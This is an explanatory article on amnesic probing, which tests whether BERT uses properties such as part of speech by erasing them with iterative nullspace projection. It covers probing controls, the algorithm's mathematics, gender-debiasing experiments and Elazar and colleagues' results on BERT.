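# Amnesic probing and how well iterative nullspace projection removes a property

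## Why finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it

Amnesic probing tests whether a language model relies on a particular kind of information, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. The experimenter deletes that information from the model's internal vectors and measures how much worse the model performs its task. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced the method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020; journal version 2021). They used iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to delete the information. This algorithm repeatedly finds the directions a simple classifier uses to predict that information and removes them.

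Amnesic probing grew out of dissatisfaction with an older method, probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a model's internal vectors. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about that property. For some years, people tended to assume that the model therefore used this information.

### BERT and its two settings

The first amnesic experiments used BERT, a network that Google researchers trained to fill in missing words. The base version, tiny by current standards, has 110 million parameters in 12 layers (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). BERT takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. At each layer it computes a vector of 768 numbers for every token, called the token's representation at that layer. The layers mix in information from the words on both sides, so "line"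 has different representations in "a hard line" and "a line of code".

Devlin and colleagues picked 15 percent of the tokens at random and trained BERT to predict the originals. They replaced 80 percent of the picked tokens with a mask marker and 10 percent with a random token, and left the last 10 percent unchanged. An output layer makes each prediction by turning the token's final representation into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

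Take the sentence "The oboist Heinz Holliger has taken a hard line about the problems." In the masked setting, the experimenter hides "line" behind the mask marker, leaves the other words in place, and checks whether BERT ranks "line" first. In the non-masked setting "line" stays visible in the input, and the check is the same. That sounds like a giveaway, and it nearly is: on the corpus that Elazar and colleagues used for part of speech, intact BERT gets 94.12 percent of words right in the non-masked setting and 56.98 percent in the masked one. (It probably misses some visible words because its training included random substitutions, so that the word in the input was not always the right answer.)

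Both settings matter because researchers usually probe the non-masked representations, while BERT was trained mostly on masked ones. A property could help the model recover a visible word but do little to help it predict a hidden one, or the reverse. Besides accuracy, Elazar and colleagues report the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much deleting the property changes the whole probability distribution over words. It is zero if the distribution stays the same, and it detects changes even when the top-ranked word stays the same.

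### Tags, labels and linear probes

Part-of-speech tags come in a coarse and a fine version. *A Universal Part-of-Speech Tagset* (Petrov, Das and McDonald, 2011) proposed the coarse set, which has twelve categories, including nouns, verbs, determiners and punctuation. The fine set for English has 45. In the oboist sentence, which comes from that paper, "has" and "taken" are both verbs in the coarse set, while the fine set tags "has" as a third-person singular present verb and "taken" as a past participle. "Oboist", "Holliger" and "problems" are all nouns in the coarse set, but the fine set separates the singular noun from the proper name and the plural.

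Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role in relation to another word. For example, "Holliger" is the subject of "taken", "line" is its object, and "hard" modifies "line". The data for the BERT experiments has 41 such labels.

A linear probe for these properties is about as simple as a classifier gets. For each tag *k* it holds a list of 768 weights **w**ₖ and a constant *b*ₖ. Given a representation **h**, it computes a score

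*s*ₖ = **w**ₖ · **h** + *b*ₖ

by multiplying each number in **h** by its weight and adding everything up, and it outputs the tag with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's weights, and BERT itself stays frozen. In the non-masked setting such a probe recovers the coarse tag of 92.34 percent of words, where always guessing the commonest tag would give 31.76.

The probe can therefore decode part of speech from BERT's representations. But its weights were trained to predict tags, while those of BERT's output layer were trained to predict words, so the two need not use the same directions in the representations.

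### What a probe's success leaves open

Even the claim that a model contains the information needs care, because some of a probe's score may come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. To measure how much, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built what they call a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed tag, drawn at random from the 45 fine-grained part-of-speech tags in roughly the proportions in which real tags occur. If "line" drew the tag for a past-tense verb, every "line" in the corpus carried that tag, whatever the sentence. These tags don't follow English grammar, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word from its vector and memorising that word's tag.

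They trained probes on both labellings, using the first layer of ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real tags and 71.2 on the random ones. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored about the same on the real tags (97.3) but much higher on the random ones (92.8). With only 10 hidden units, it scored 97.2 on the real tags and 80.6 on the random ones. In a related task, where the probe had to identify which word each word depends on, the larger probe did slightly better on an arbitrary rule (93.0) than on real syntax (92.3).

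Hewitt and Liang's remedy was to report selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones. Selectivity can rank layers differently than accuracy does. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer has higher part-of-speech accuracy than its second (97.2% to 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 points to 31.4). One explanation is that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer, and the probe relies on it.

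One fair objection to this reasoning is that a high control score is not entirely due to the probe, since the random tag depends only on the word's identity, which the representation does encode. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its own prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random tags. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, prefer to measure the amount of data needed to transmit both the probe and the labels. Accuracy alone is still inadequate, and even a perfect measure of what a probe can extract would not show whether the model uses that information.

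Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, addressed that question by building tasks for which a property could not help. Their main task was natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. Out of 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so a model trained on these pairs had nothing to gain from distinguishing past from present. They then probed the trained models for tense on separate sentences, where guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

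Training a model only on pairs in a single tense barely changed how accurately a probe could identify tense. For one model, a recurrent network that averages its states over the sentence, the probe was right 82.79 percent of the time, compared with 82.93 percent when the same network was trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. The differences were also small when the training pairs all had singular subjects, and when they all had singular objects.

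Much of the tense information came from the networks' starting word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. With the full training set, starting the same network from random vectors instead lowered its tense score from 82.48 to 61.4, which is still above chance. With random vectors too, the past-only training barely lowered the score (63.07 against 63.75).

Ravichander and colleagues sorted the sentences with an automatic rule that agreed with the established tense labels only 89.37 percent of the time, so some present-tense sentences will have slipped through. An artificial version of the task avoids this problem. Its "sentences" were strings of the letters a and b, and one string counted as implying another if both began with the same letter. Half the strings had a c inserted at random. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.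 Smaller networks did the task equally well while carrying less of this irrelevant information, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the reason networks retain it. Ravichander and colleagues left networks of BERT's type to later work, but their finding that a property can score highly on a probe without being used at all doesn't depend on the architecture. By 2026 this was background knowledge. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) still subtract control-task scores from their probing results, and they note in passing that a model need not rely on information that can be decoded from it.

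### What deleting a property could show

Elazar and colleagues reason that if a model uses a property for a task, removing that property should hurt its performance. For example, they remove part-of-speech information from BERT's representation of the word "ran", pass the result to the output layer, and check whether the prediction changes.

If Z has been removed from a model's representations and performance does not drop, the model was not relying on Z. People usually want to infer that the model used Z because performance dropped, but this does not follow, since removing information from a vector can hurt performance for many other reasons. Ravichander and colleagues make a similar point about suppressing a property during training, where they count unharmed performance as informative but not harmed performance.

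So the test needs two things from the deletion. All of Z has to go, or else an undamaged model may simply be using what remains. And only Z may go, or else the damage may come from losing something different. Elazar and colleagues call these completeness and selectivity. (The second word is overworked. It is also Hewitt and Liang's name for the gap between real and random scores, and Elazar and colleagues use it a second time for the check in which they give the true labels back to the edited model. "Gold-label control" is a clearer name for that check.)

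Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, lay the complete test out in four steps:

1. Confirm with a probe that the representation contains the property.
2. Delete the property and see whether the task suffers.
3. Check that it suffers more than it does after the deletion of an equal number of random directions.
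4. Give the property back explicitly and see whether performance returns to near its old level.

The last two steps are included because nobody can directly inspect whether only Z was removed. Removing only Z may not always be possible. Elazar and colleagues concede that a network may have no separate representation of part of speech, and that many properties may be intertwined. For example, English has only a few determiners, so learning that a hidden word is a determiner greatly narrows down which word it could be.

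### Directions, projections and rank

To see how a property can be deleted from a list of numbers, suppose a toy model represents each word with two numbers instead of 768, so that each word is a point on graph paper. Nouns cluster around (3, 1) and verbs around (1, 3). Within each group, rare words are towards the bottom left and common words towards the top right. For example, a rare noun is at (2, 0) and a common one at (4, 2), while a rare verb is at (0, 2) and a common one at (2, 4).

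A direction is an arrow on this sheet. The arrow (1, −1), down and to the right, leads from the verbs to the nouns. To delete it, move every point straight along that arrow, forwards or backwards, until it hits the diagonal line through (1, 1) and (2, 2). This move is a projection, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues compare its result to a shadow. If **u** is the arrow scaled to length 1, the formula is

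**h**′ = **h** − (**u** · **h**) **u**

The centres of the nouns and the verbs both end up at (2, 2). Rare words of either kind end up at (1, 1) and common ones at (3, 3). The positions no longer differ by part of speech but still differ by word frequency, as the test requires.

Suppose the classifier that picked the direction had relied only on the first number, which is mostly larger for nouns. Deleting that number leaves the second, which still tends to be higher for verbs, so some information about part of speech remains. Another round deletes the second number too, which moves every point to (0, 0) and removes all other information along with the part of speech. The toy model's predictions would then collapse whether or not it had ever used the part of speech.

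The geometry is the same with 768 numbers, but there are more directions to choose from. A subspace is everything reachable by combining a given set of directions. One direction gives a line, two independent directions give a plane, and so on. Rank is the number of independent directions left. The toy cloud starts at rank 2 and falls to rank 1 after one deletion and rank 0 after two. Rank is only a rough guide to damage, since some directions matter to the model far more than others.

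A linear probe's weight vectors span its rowspace. The directions at right angles to the rowspace make up the nullspace and have no effect on the probe's scores. Projecting every representation onto the nullspace reduces each score *s*ₖ to its constant *b*ₖ, so this probe outputs the same tag for every word. A new probe trained on the projected representations may still be able to predict the tags, so INLP repeats the training and projection.

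Researchers disagree about what the resulting damage means. Elazar and colleagues read it as evidence that BERT uses the property, provided the damage exceeds that from random deletions. Critics object that the projection removes much more than the property. Another objection is that it leaves traces of the property, which the model might still use. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues think the test is sound but needs a better removal method, one that makes fewer or smaller changes. A more radical view is that experimenters should change the property, say from noun to verb, instead of deleting it, and see whether the predicted word changes to match.

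## How iterative nullspace projection works

Iterative nullspace projection began as a way to make classifiers fairer. A classifier that sorts job applications may base its decisions on the applicant's gender if its input vectors encode it. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) proposed deleting this information from the vectors before the classifier receives them.

Before INLP, some researchers picked directions by hand, such as the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she", and projected them out. Others trained the network against an adversary, a second network that tries to predict the property from the first network's vectors. Adversaries are hard to train, and a newly trained classifier can often still recover the property afterwards. INLP also projects out directions, but it learns them from labelled data and doesn't change the network's weights.

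The goal is linear guardedness, which Ravfogel and colleagues define to mean that no linear classifier should predict the property from the edited vectors more accurately than always guessing the most common label would. They also want the edit to reduce performance on the vectors' intended task as little as possible.

### The algorithm

The experimenter starts with a set of representations and a label for each, such as the word's part of speech, and then proceeds as follows:

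1. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels, and stack its weight vectors as the rows of a matrix **W**.
2. Compute the matrix **P** that projects onto the nullspace of **W**. Every representation **h** now satisfies **W**(**Ph**) = 0, which makes this classifier useless.
3. Project all the representations and train a new classifier on the result.
4. Project out the new classifier's directions as well, and continue until a newly trained classifier hardly beats the majority guess.

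The product of these projections is a single matrix, which the experimenter can apply to any other representation from the same layer. Ravfogel and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance. For amnesic probing, Elazar and colleagues instead stop when the latest classifier's accuracy on held-out data is within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label.

With two labels, **W** has a single row, and each round deletes one direction by the formula from the graph-paper example. With *k* labels, **W** has *k* rows, and a round can delete up to *k* directions. For the 41 dependency labels in the masked setting, Elazar and colleagues list 820 deleted directions, or 20 rounds of 41. BERT's representations have only 768 numbers, so those 820 directions can't all be independent. Elazar and colleagues also give the number of labels as the rank lost per round,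 but this can only be an upper limit.

### Why the rounds fit together

A product of projections is not always a projection, because applying a projection a second time must change nothing. For example, projecting the point (1, 0) onto the horizontal axis and then onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5). Repeating both steps gives (0.25, 0.25), and each further repetition shrinks the point again.

INLP avoids this because each classifier's weights are orthogonal (at right angles) to those of all earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this orthogonality for two labels, assuming the loss is convex and training uses stochastic gradient descent starting from zero weights. Each training step then adds a multiple of an input vector to the weights. After the first round, every input lies in the nullspace of the first weight vector **w**₁. Sums and multiples of vectors in a nullspace stay in it,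 so the second weight vector **w**₂ also lies there, which means **w**₁ · **w**₂ = 0.

The rest follows from this. Write **R**ᵢ for the projection onto the rowspace of classifier *i*, and **I** for the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The projection onto the nullspace is **P**ᵢ = **I** − **R**ᵢ. Since the rowspaces are at right angles, **R**₁**R**₂ = 0, and so

**P**₁**P**₂ = (**I** − **R**₁)(**I** − **R**₂) = **I** − **R**₁ − **R**₂

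The order of the two projections makes no difference, and applying their product twice has the same effect as applying it once. The product projects onto the intersection of the two nullspaces, which contains exactly the vectors that both classifiers' weights map to zero. By induction, the same holds for any number of rounds.

In practice, rounding errors build up when a computer multiplies many matrices, and real training may not meet the conditions of the proof. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore store the rowspace projections and use a formula from the mathematician Adi Ben-Israel, in which N stands for "nullspace of":

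N(**w**₁) ∩ … ∩ N(**w**ₙ) = N(**R**₁ + … + **R**ₙ)

This holds because the sum sends a vector to zero only if every **R**ᵢ does. If some **R**ᵢ didn't, the vector would have a part of positive squared length in its rowspace, and squared lengths can't cancel. After each round, the experimenter recomputes the whole projection from this sum and applies it to the original data. The result is a true projection onto the intersection of the nullspaces, even if the classifiers are not quite orthogonal.

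Another lemma limits how much one round can distort distances. If **u** is the deleted direction, scaled to length 1, the distance between two vectors **g** and **h** shrinks by at most |**u** · **g** − **u** · **h**|. Ravfogel and colleagues describe this bound as the difference between the vectors' gender components and conclude that two equally male-biased words stay exactly as far apart as before. That conclusion assumes the classifier's direction contains only gender, which need not be true.

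### Two rounds where one would do

Ravfogel and colleagues say INLP needs repeated rounds because several directions can each capture part of a property, as in the graph-paper example, where both numbers differed between nouns and verbs. But INLP can need a second round even when only one number differs between the classes.

Suppose each item belongs to one of two equally common classes, A and B, and is described by two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Each class has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, centred on (1, 0) for A and (−1, 0) for B. Within each class, both numbers have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The distribution of *x*₂ is the same in A and B, so knowing *x*₂ alone does not help you predict the class.

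A good classifier will use *x*₂ anyway, because it cancels noise in *x*₁. Such a variable is called a suppressor, and Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analyse a general version of this set-up in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. Suppose an item of class B has *x*₁ = 0.5 and *x*₂ = 1.8. Going by *x*₁ alone, you would put it in A. But the high *x*₂ suggests that noise has pushed both numbers up, and subtracting 0.8 × 1.8 from 0.5 gives −0.94, which is on B's side.

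For two equally common clouds of the same shape, the best weights are the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix times the difference between the means. The covariance matrix has rows (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), so its inverse has rows (2.78, −2.22) and (−2.22, 2.78). The means differ by (2, 0). Multiplying the inverse by this difference gives (5.56, −4.44), which points in the same direction as (1, −0.8), so the classifier computes *x*₁ − 0.8*x*₂ and checks the sign.

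This score averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B. Its variance is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The classifier makes an error only when noise moves the score across zero, which is 1/0.6 = 1.67 standard deviations from each class's mean. It is therefore right 95.2 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for *x*₁ alone.

INLP now deletes the direction (1, −0.8). The centre of A moves to

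(1, 0) − (1/1.64) × (1, −0.8) = (0.39, 0.49)

where 1.64 is the squared length of (1, −0.8). The centre of B moves to (−0.39, −0.49). All items now lie on the line through (0.8, 1), and the only score left to compute is 0.8*x*₁ + *x*₂, in terms of the original numbers. It averages 0.8 in A and −0.8 in B, with variance 0.64 + 1 + 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.92 and standard deviation 1.71. Each average is 0.47 standard deviations from zero, so a new classifier is right 68.0 percent of the time. That is well above chance, and INLP goes on to delete (0.8, 1) too.

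| Directions deleted | Centres of A and B | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | 95.2% |
| (1, −0.8) | (0.39, 0.49) and (−0.39, −0.49) | 68.0% |
| (1, −0.8) and (0.8, 1) | both (0, 0) | 50% |

Every item is now at the origin. INLP has removed the class information, but it has also removed *x*₂, which contained none of it. Deleting *x*₁ alone would have been enough. Two later methods, mean projection and LEACE, each remove the class information in one step here and keep *x*₂. If a language model used *x*₂ but not the class to predict words, INLP would ruin its predictions, and an experimenter might conclude that the model had been using the class.

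The correlation causes this problem. If it is *c* instead of 0.8, the first round deletes the direction (1, −*c*), which leaves the centres *c*/√(1 + 3*c*²) standard deviations from zero. With no correlation, one round removes the property completely. When *c* is 0.3, the second classifier is about 60 percent accurate, and its accuracy approaches 69 percent as *c* approaches 1. The distance lemma also seems less reassuring in this example. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same *x*₁, but the first round reduces the distance between them from 2 to 1.56 because they differ along (1, −0.8).

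In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) make the same point in general form for linear regression, where a predictor of a number replaces the classifier. They prove that deleting one direction, the covariance between the representations and the property, is enough. INLP instead starts by deleting the direction of the best predictor's weights, which is generally different. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the covariance in the example is (1, 0), while the best predictor's weights point along (1, −0.8). So INLP eventually removes the property, but it may delete more directions than necessary.

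*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) credits the two-feature example to Stefan Haufe and colleagues. It argues that the meaning of "using a feature" is unclear, because a linear model can give a large weight to a feature with no statistical link to the class. In INLP, this means a direction can help a probe predict part of speech even if values along that direction do not differ between the parts of speech.

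The choice of classifier can also make repetition necessary. Ravfogel and colleagues mostly used linear support vector machines (SVMs), which place the boundary where the gap between the classes is widest. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) point out in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that this boundary depends on the outermost points of each class. Points well inside a class have little or no influence on it, even if they are most of the data. After the projection, the inner points of different classes may still be largely separate, so a new classifier can tell them apart.

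*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact condition for when nothing is left for a linear predictor to use. No linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, if and only if all classes have the same mean. In the example, the means become equal only after the second round. Accuracy is a weaker test, particularly when one label is much more common than the others. Suppose that 90 percent of the items left on the line after the first round belonged to A. The best linear classifier would then be right 90.1 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for always guessing A. Elazar and colleagues' stopping rule would end the run there, even though the two means still differed.

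### The original tests on gender

Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 most male-biased and the 7,500 most female-biased, measured along the direction from "she" to "he", plus 7,500 neutral ones. They ran 35 rounds with an SVM trained to tell the three groups apart. Before INLP, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100 percent accuracy. Afterwards, linear accuracy fell to 49.3 percent, which is chance level, but a small nonlinear network still classified 85.0 percent correctly.

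Ravfogel and colleagues also compared learned directions with hand-picked ones. Linear accuracy was 54.4 percent after ten rounds of INLP, but still 80.7 percent after they deleted ten differences between paired words such as "woman" and "man". They conclude that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would not think of. The comparison may be a little unfair, because they count ten rounds as ten directions, but a classifier with three classes can use up to three directions per round. If they used the three-class version here too, INLP may have deleted as many as 30 directions.

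Thirty-five rounds were probably more than necessary. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment, accuracy fell to 50.51 percent after 14 rounds with two classes, and to 34.9 percent after 12 rounds with three. But in their own rerun, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues found that INLP had not reduced accuracy to chance after 20 directions. So the number of rounds needed seems to depend on details of the set-up.

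Ravfogel and colleagues were puzzled that INLP improved GloVe's results on SimLex-999, a list of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The correlation between GloVe's similarities and the human ratings rose from 0.373 to 0.489. They suggested that gender might have been distorting the similarities. Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the gain came between rounds 8 and 14, when a linear classifier could hardly detect gender any more. When they replaced the rounds after round 8 with random projections, the correlation was still 0.486 on average. Even 35 random projections with no INLP gave 0.447, so most of the improvement came from having fewer dimensions.

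The second main test used 393,423 short biographies from the web, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions. In the BERT version, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the profession from the final representation of a special token that BERT places at the start of every text. They then ran INLP with 300 SVMs, enough to delete up to 300 of the 768 directions, and retrained the profession classifier on what was left. They trained each SVM to predict gender within a single, randomly chosen profession, because gender might otherwise have been hard to predict overall but still easy to predict among, say, nurses.

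The classifier's accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent, but it became fairer. The gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly recognises their profession, combined over all professions as a root mean square, fell from 0.184 to 0.095. The correlation between the gap in a profession and the share of women in it also fell, from 0.883 to 0.470.

In a rerun on the biographies, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues first compressed BERT's representations to 300 dimensions. Removing one INLP direction lowered gender accuracy only from 99.32 to 98.98 percent. Removing a hundred lowered it to 53.21 percent, about the majority rate, and reduced profession accuracy from 79.14 to 71.94 percent.

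In a smaller experiment in the 2020 paper, INLP reduced task accuracy more when the property it removed was correlated with the task. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a network to judge whether tweets were happy or sad, then used INLP to remove information about the writer's race, which was inferred from dialect. When each group wrote half of the happy tweets and half of the sad ones, INLP lowered accuracy from 76 to 75 percent. When the researchers skewed the data so that speakers of African American English wrote 80 percent of the happy tweets and 20 percent of the sad ones, INLP lowered accuracy from 84 to 67 percent.

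Fairness requires some of that loss, because race had become a good clue to sentiment. But 67 percent is lower than the 75 percent that remained in the balanced data, where race was no help. INLP probably removed some information about sentiment along with race, although the network may also have learned less about sentiment from the skewed data.

### From fairness to causal claims

When INLP is used for fairness, the user can see a loss of this kind and decide whether to accept it. In the most skewed tweet data, accuracy hardly fell over the first 180 rounds while the gap between the groups shrank a lot, and someone who cares more about accuracy can stop there. The user also retrains the final layer on the edited vectors, so it can adapt to the information that remains. If INLP removes somewhat more than gender, the classifier becomes slightly less accurate but no less fair.

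Elazar and colleagues adopted INLP for amnesic probing in the same year (three of the four had also worked on *Null It Out*). They wanted to study the original BERT model, which adversarial training would have changed. INLP needed only the model's existing representations.

Excess removal is a much more serious problem in amnesic probing than in INLP's original use. Amnesic probing treats the fall in accuracy as evidence that BERT uses the property, and BERT's output layer is not retrained to adapt to the removal. If INLP also deletes something like *x*₂, the resulting loss of accuracy makes BERT seem to rely on the property more than it does.

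## The case that the damage shows use: the 2021 experiments on BERT

In a February 2021 talk, Elazar and colleagues presented the basic idea that a model uses a property if removing it changes the model's behaviour, and doesn't use it otherwise. But they knew that INLP might remove more than the property, so in the paper they count damage as evidence of use only if INLP does more harm than random deletion and giving back the true labels repairs most of the damage.

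### The set-up

Elazar and colleagues studied the uncased version of BERT-base, which converts all text to lower case. They treated it as an encoder *h*, the stack of layers that produces the representation *h*(*x*) of a word *x*, followed by a classifier *c*, the output layer. They used INLP to find a projection **P** and compared *c*(*h*(*x*)) with *c*(**P** *h*(*x*)), leaving BERT's original weights unchanged.

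In the main experiments, they delete the property from the output of the last layer. This suits INLP because, as they pointed out in the talk, BERT then only multiplies the representation by a matrix. Each vocabulary word's score is a weighted sum of the representation's 768 numbers, as a tag's score is in a linear probe. If linear probes can't find part of speech in the edited representation, no single word's score should predict it well either. INLP suits earlier layers less well, because BERT still processes their output nonlinearly.

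Three of the six properties are coarse part of speech, fine part of speech and dependency labels, all from the English Universal Dependency Treebank. The other three come from OntoNotes, another annotated corpus. One is named-entity labels, which mark words that belong to the name of something such as a person, place or organisation. "Heinz" and "Holliger" would both count as parts of a person's name. The most common label, presumably the one for words outside any name, covers 86 percent of words. The last two properties are whether a phrase starts at a word and whether one ends there. In "a hard line", the phrase starts at "a" and ends at "line".

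For each property, they trained INLP's linear SVMs on 100,000 random tokens and stopped once a new SVM came within one point of the majority guess. They measured the damage by word accuracy and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With *p*(*w*) for the probability that BERT gives to word *w* before the deletion, and *q*(*w*) for its probability afterwards, the divergence is

D(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

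summed over the whole vocabulary. Suppose BERT first gives "line" a probability of 0.9 and "stance" 0.1, and after the deletion 0.6 and 0.4. "Line" still ranks first, so accuracy stays the same, but the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23.

For coarse part of speech with the word visible, the average divergence was 0.36 after random deletion and 3.21 after INLP. If BERT is certain of a word beforehand, the divergence depends only on the word's probability afterwards. A divergence of 0.36 then means that probability fell to 70 percent, and 3.21 means it fell to 4 percent.

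### How the controls work

For the random-direction control, Elazar and colleagues draw one random vector for each direction INLP deleted, then build a projection by intersecting the vectors' nullspaces, as INLP does. If INLP harms word prediction more than this random projection does, they conclude that INLP removed directions that matter for predicting words. If the random projection does as much harm or more, they conclude that there is no evidence that BERT uses the property.

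In *When Bert Forgets How To POS*, an earlier version of the paper, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) concluded that a property is not significant for the task if removing it and removing random directions did similar harm. The later version's more cautious wording is better, because a large deletion can ruin the predictions so badly that no difference shows.

"Amnesic Probing" includes a gold-label control because a classifier can rely on any feature that correlates with the property. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical role, so INLP may delete position along with role. To check for this, the control attaches 32 numbers to each edited representation, for a total of 800. These numbers depend only on the word's true label, so every determiner gets the same 32. They start random, and training adjusts them together with the output layer while the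 rest of BERT stays frozen.

If accuracy returns to its old level, Elazar and colleagues treat the loss of the property as enough to explain the damage. They concede that INLP may also have removed other things, which the retrained model can make up for once it has the labels. If accuracy does not return, INLP must have removed something that the labels can't replace.

"Amnesic Probing" also considers a control that runs INLP on probes for Hewitt and Liang's random tags and compares the damage with that from removing a real property. The paper advises against this control because a probe can predict random tags only by recognising words. Deleting the directions it uses makes words harder to tell apart, which is bound to hurt a model whose job is to name the word. The paper reports the test anyway, on hidden words. Accuracy fell faster than it did for random directions but more slowly than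 it did for the real properties, which gives a little extra support to the paper's view that the damage shows use.

### Results when the word is visible

| Property | Classes | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Words right, intact | After INLP | After random deletion | With gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 76.00 | 94.12 | 7.05 | 12.31 | 73.78 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.50 | 94.12 | 12.31 | 56.47 | 92.68 |
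| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.34 | 94.12 | 61.92 | 89.65 | 97.26 |
| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 93.53 | 94.00 | 83.14 | 92.56 | 96.06 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 85.12 | 94.00 | 94.21 | 93.75 | 96.96 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 83.09 | 94.00 | 94.32 | 93.86 | 96.93 |

The result for coarse part of speech supports the paper's case best. INLP deletes 264 directions, over a third of the total, and accuracy falls by 32 points. Deleting 264 random directions lowers accuracy by less than five points. So BERT's output layer depends much more on the directions that a part-of-speech probe uses than on the same number of random ones.

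When the labels are added back, accuracy rises to 97.26 percent, higher than for unedited BERT. For a fairer comparison, Elazar and colleagues also added the labels to unedited representations and retrained the output layer. This raised accuracy by three to four points, to about 97 or 98 percent. For coarse part of speech, the edited model therefore does about as well as the unedited one when both have the labels.

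The gap between INLP and random deletion is even larger for fine-grained part of speech, at 44 points, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not find such a gap when they reran the experiment. Supplying the labels brings accuracy back to 92.68 percent, slightly below the original and perhaps five points below an unedited model with labels. For named entities, the gap is 9 points, and supplying the labels restores the lost accuracy.

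The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Deleting 738 random directions leaves only 30, and BERT then predicts 12.31 percent of words correctly. When INLP chooses the directions, accuracy is only five points lower. Giving BERT the labels back raises accuracy to just 73.78 percent, and Elazar and colleagues accept that INLP must also have removed some unrelated features, which they attribute partly to the large number of directions. They still conclude that dependency information is important for word prediction. The five-point difference seems like weak evidence for that, since both versions of BERT get most words wrong.

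Deleting phrase boundaries raised accuracy slightly, by 0.21 points for phrase starts and 0.32 for phrase ends, while random deletion lowered it slightly. Yet linear probes can detect both properties with over 80 percent accuracy, compared with about 59 percent for always guessing the more common answer. Elazar and colleagues concluded that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this stage and that the information slightly interferes. They found this surprising, since phrases are closely tied to sentence structure, and suggested that BERT might use the boundaries in earlier layers.

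The paper's case is stronger because the test can also find no damage, since a test that always found damage would be worthless. But INLP deleted only 36 and 22 directions for the two phrase boundaries, so it had less scope to cause damage than with part of speech.

### Results when the word is hidden

BERT learned mostly from masked words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated all the experiments with the word hidden. Removing coarse part of speech, which took 240 directions, lowered accuracy from 56.98 to 33.28 percent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.55. They also recorded accuracy after every round of INLP. It consistently fell more steeply than with random directions, so the result does not depend on exactly where they stopped.

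With the part-of-speech labels restored, accuracy was 66.49 percent, almost ten points above intact BERT. BERT can't be sure of a hidden word's part of speech, so the true label is partly new information. Some of the rise comes from that new information, which makes it harder to tell how much of the damage the labels repaired.

For fine part of speech, accuracy fell to 6.01 percent after INLP and to 24.69 percent after random deletion. With the gold labels, it rose to 59.51 percent, again above the starting point. The earlier version of the paper gave lower gold-label figures, 52.69 percent for fine and 59.79 percent for coarse part of speech. The journal text still describes the recovery for fine part of speech as incomplete, which fits the older figure better.

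The dependency result in this setting is uninformative because INLP's nominal 820 directions covered the whole space, as did the control's. Both set every representation to zero, so accuracy is 4.67 percent and the divergence is 7.77 in both cases. BERT's output layer gets the same input for every word, so it presumably predicts the same word each time and is right whenever that word comes up. When given the gold labels, the model reaches 20.46 percent accuracy, which is the share of words it can guess from the dependency label alone.

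The other results are similar to those for visible words. Without named-entity information, accuracy fell from 57.71 to 48.39 percent, compared with 56.88 percent after random deletion. Accuracy now fell by 0.82 points without information about phrase starts and by 1.52 points without information about phrase ends. These losses are small but more than three times those from random deletion.

### Does probe accuracy predict the damage?

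Elazar and colleagues compared how well a probe can predict each property with how much removing that property hurts performance on the task. For visible words, they report a Spearman correlation of 0.085 (*p* = 0.871), on a scale from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. They conclude that probe accuracy does not indicate how important a property is for the task.

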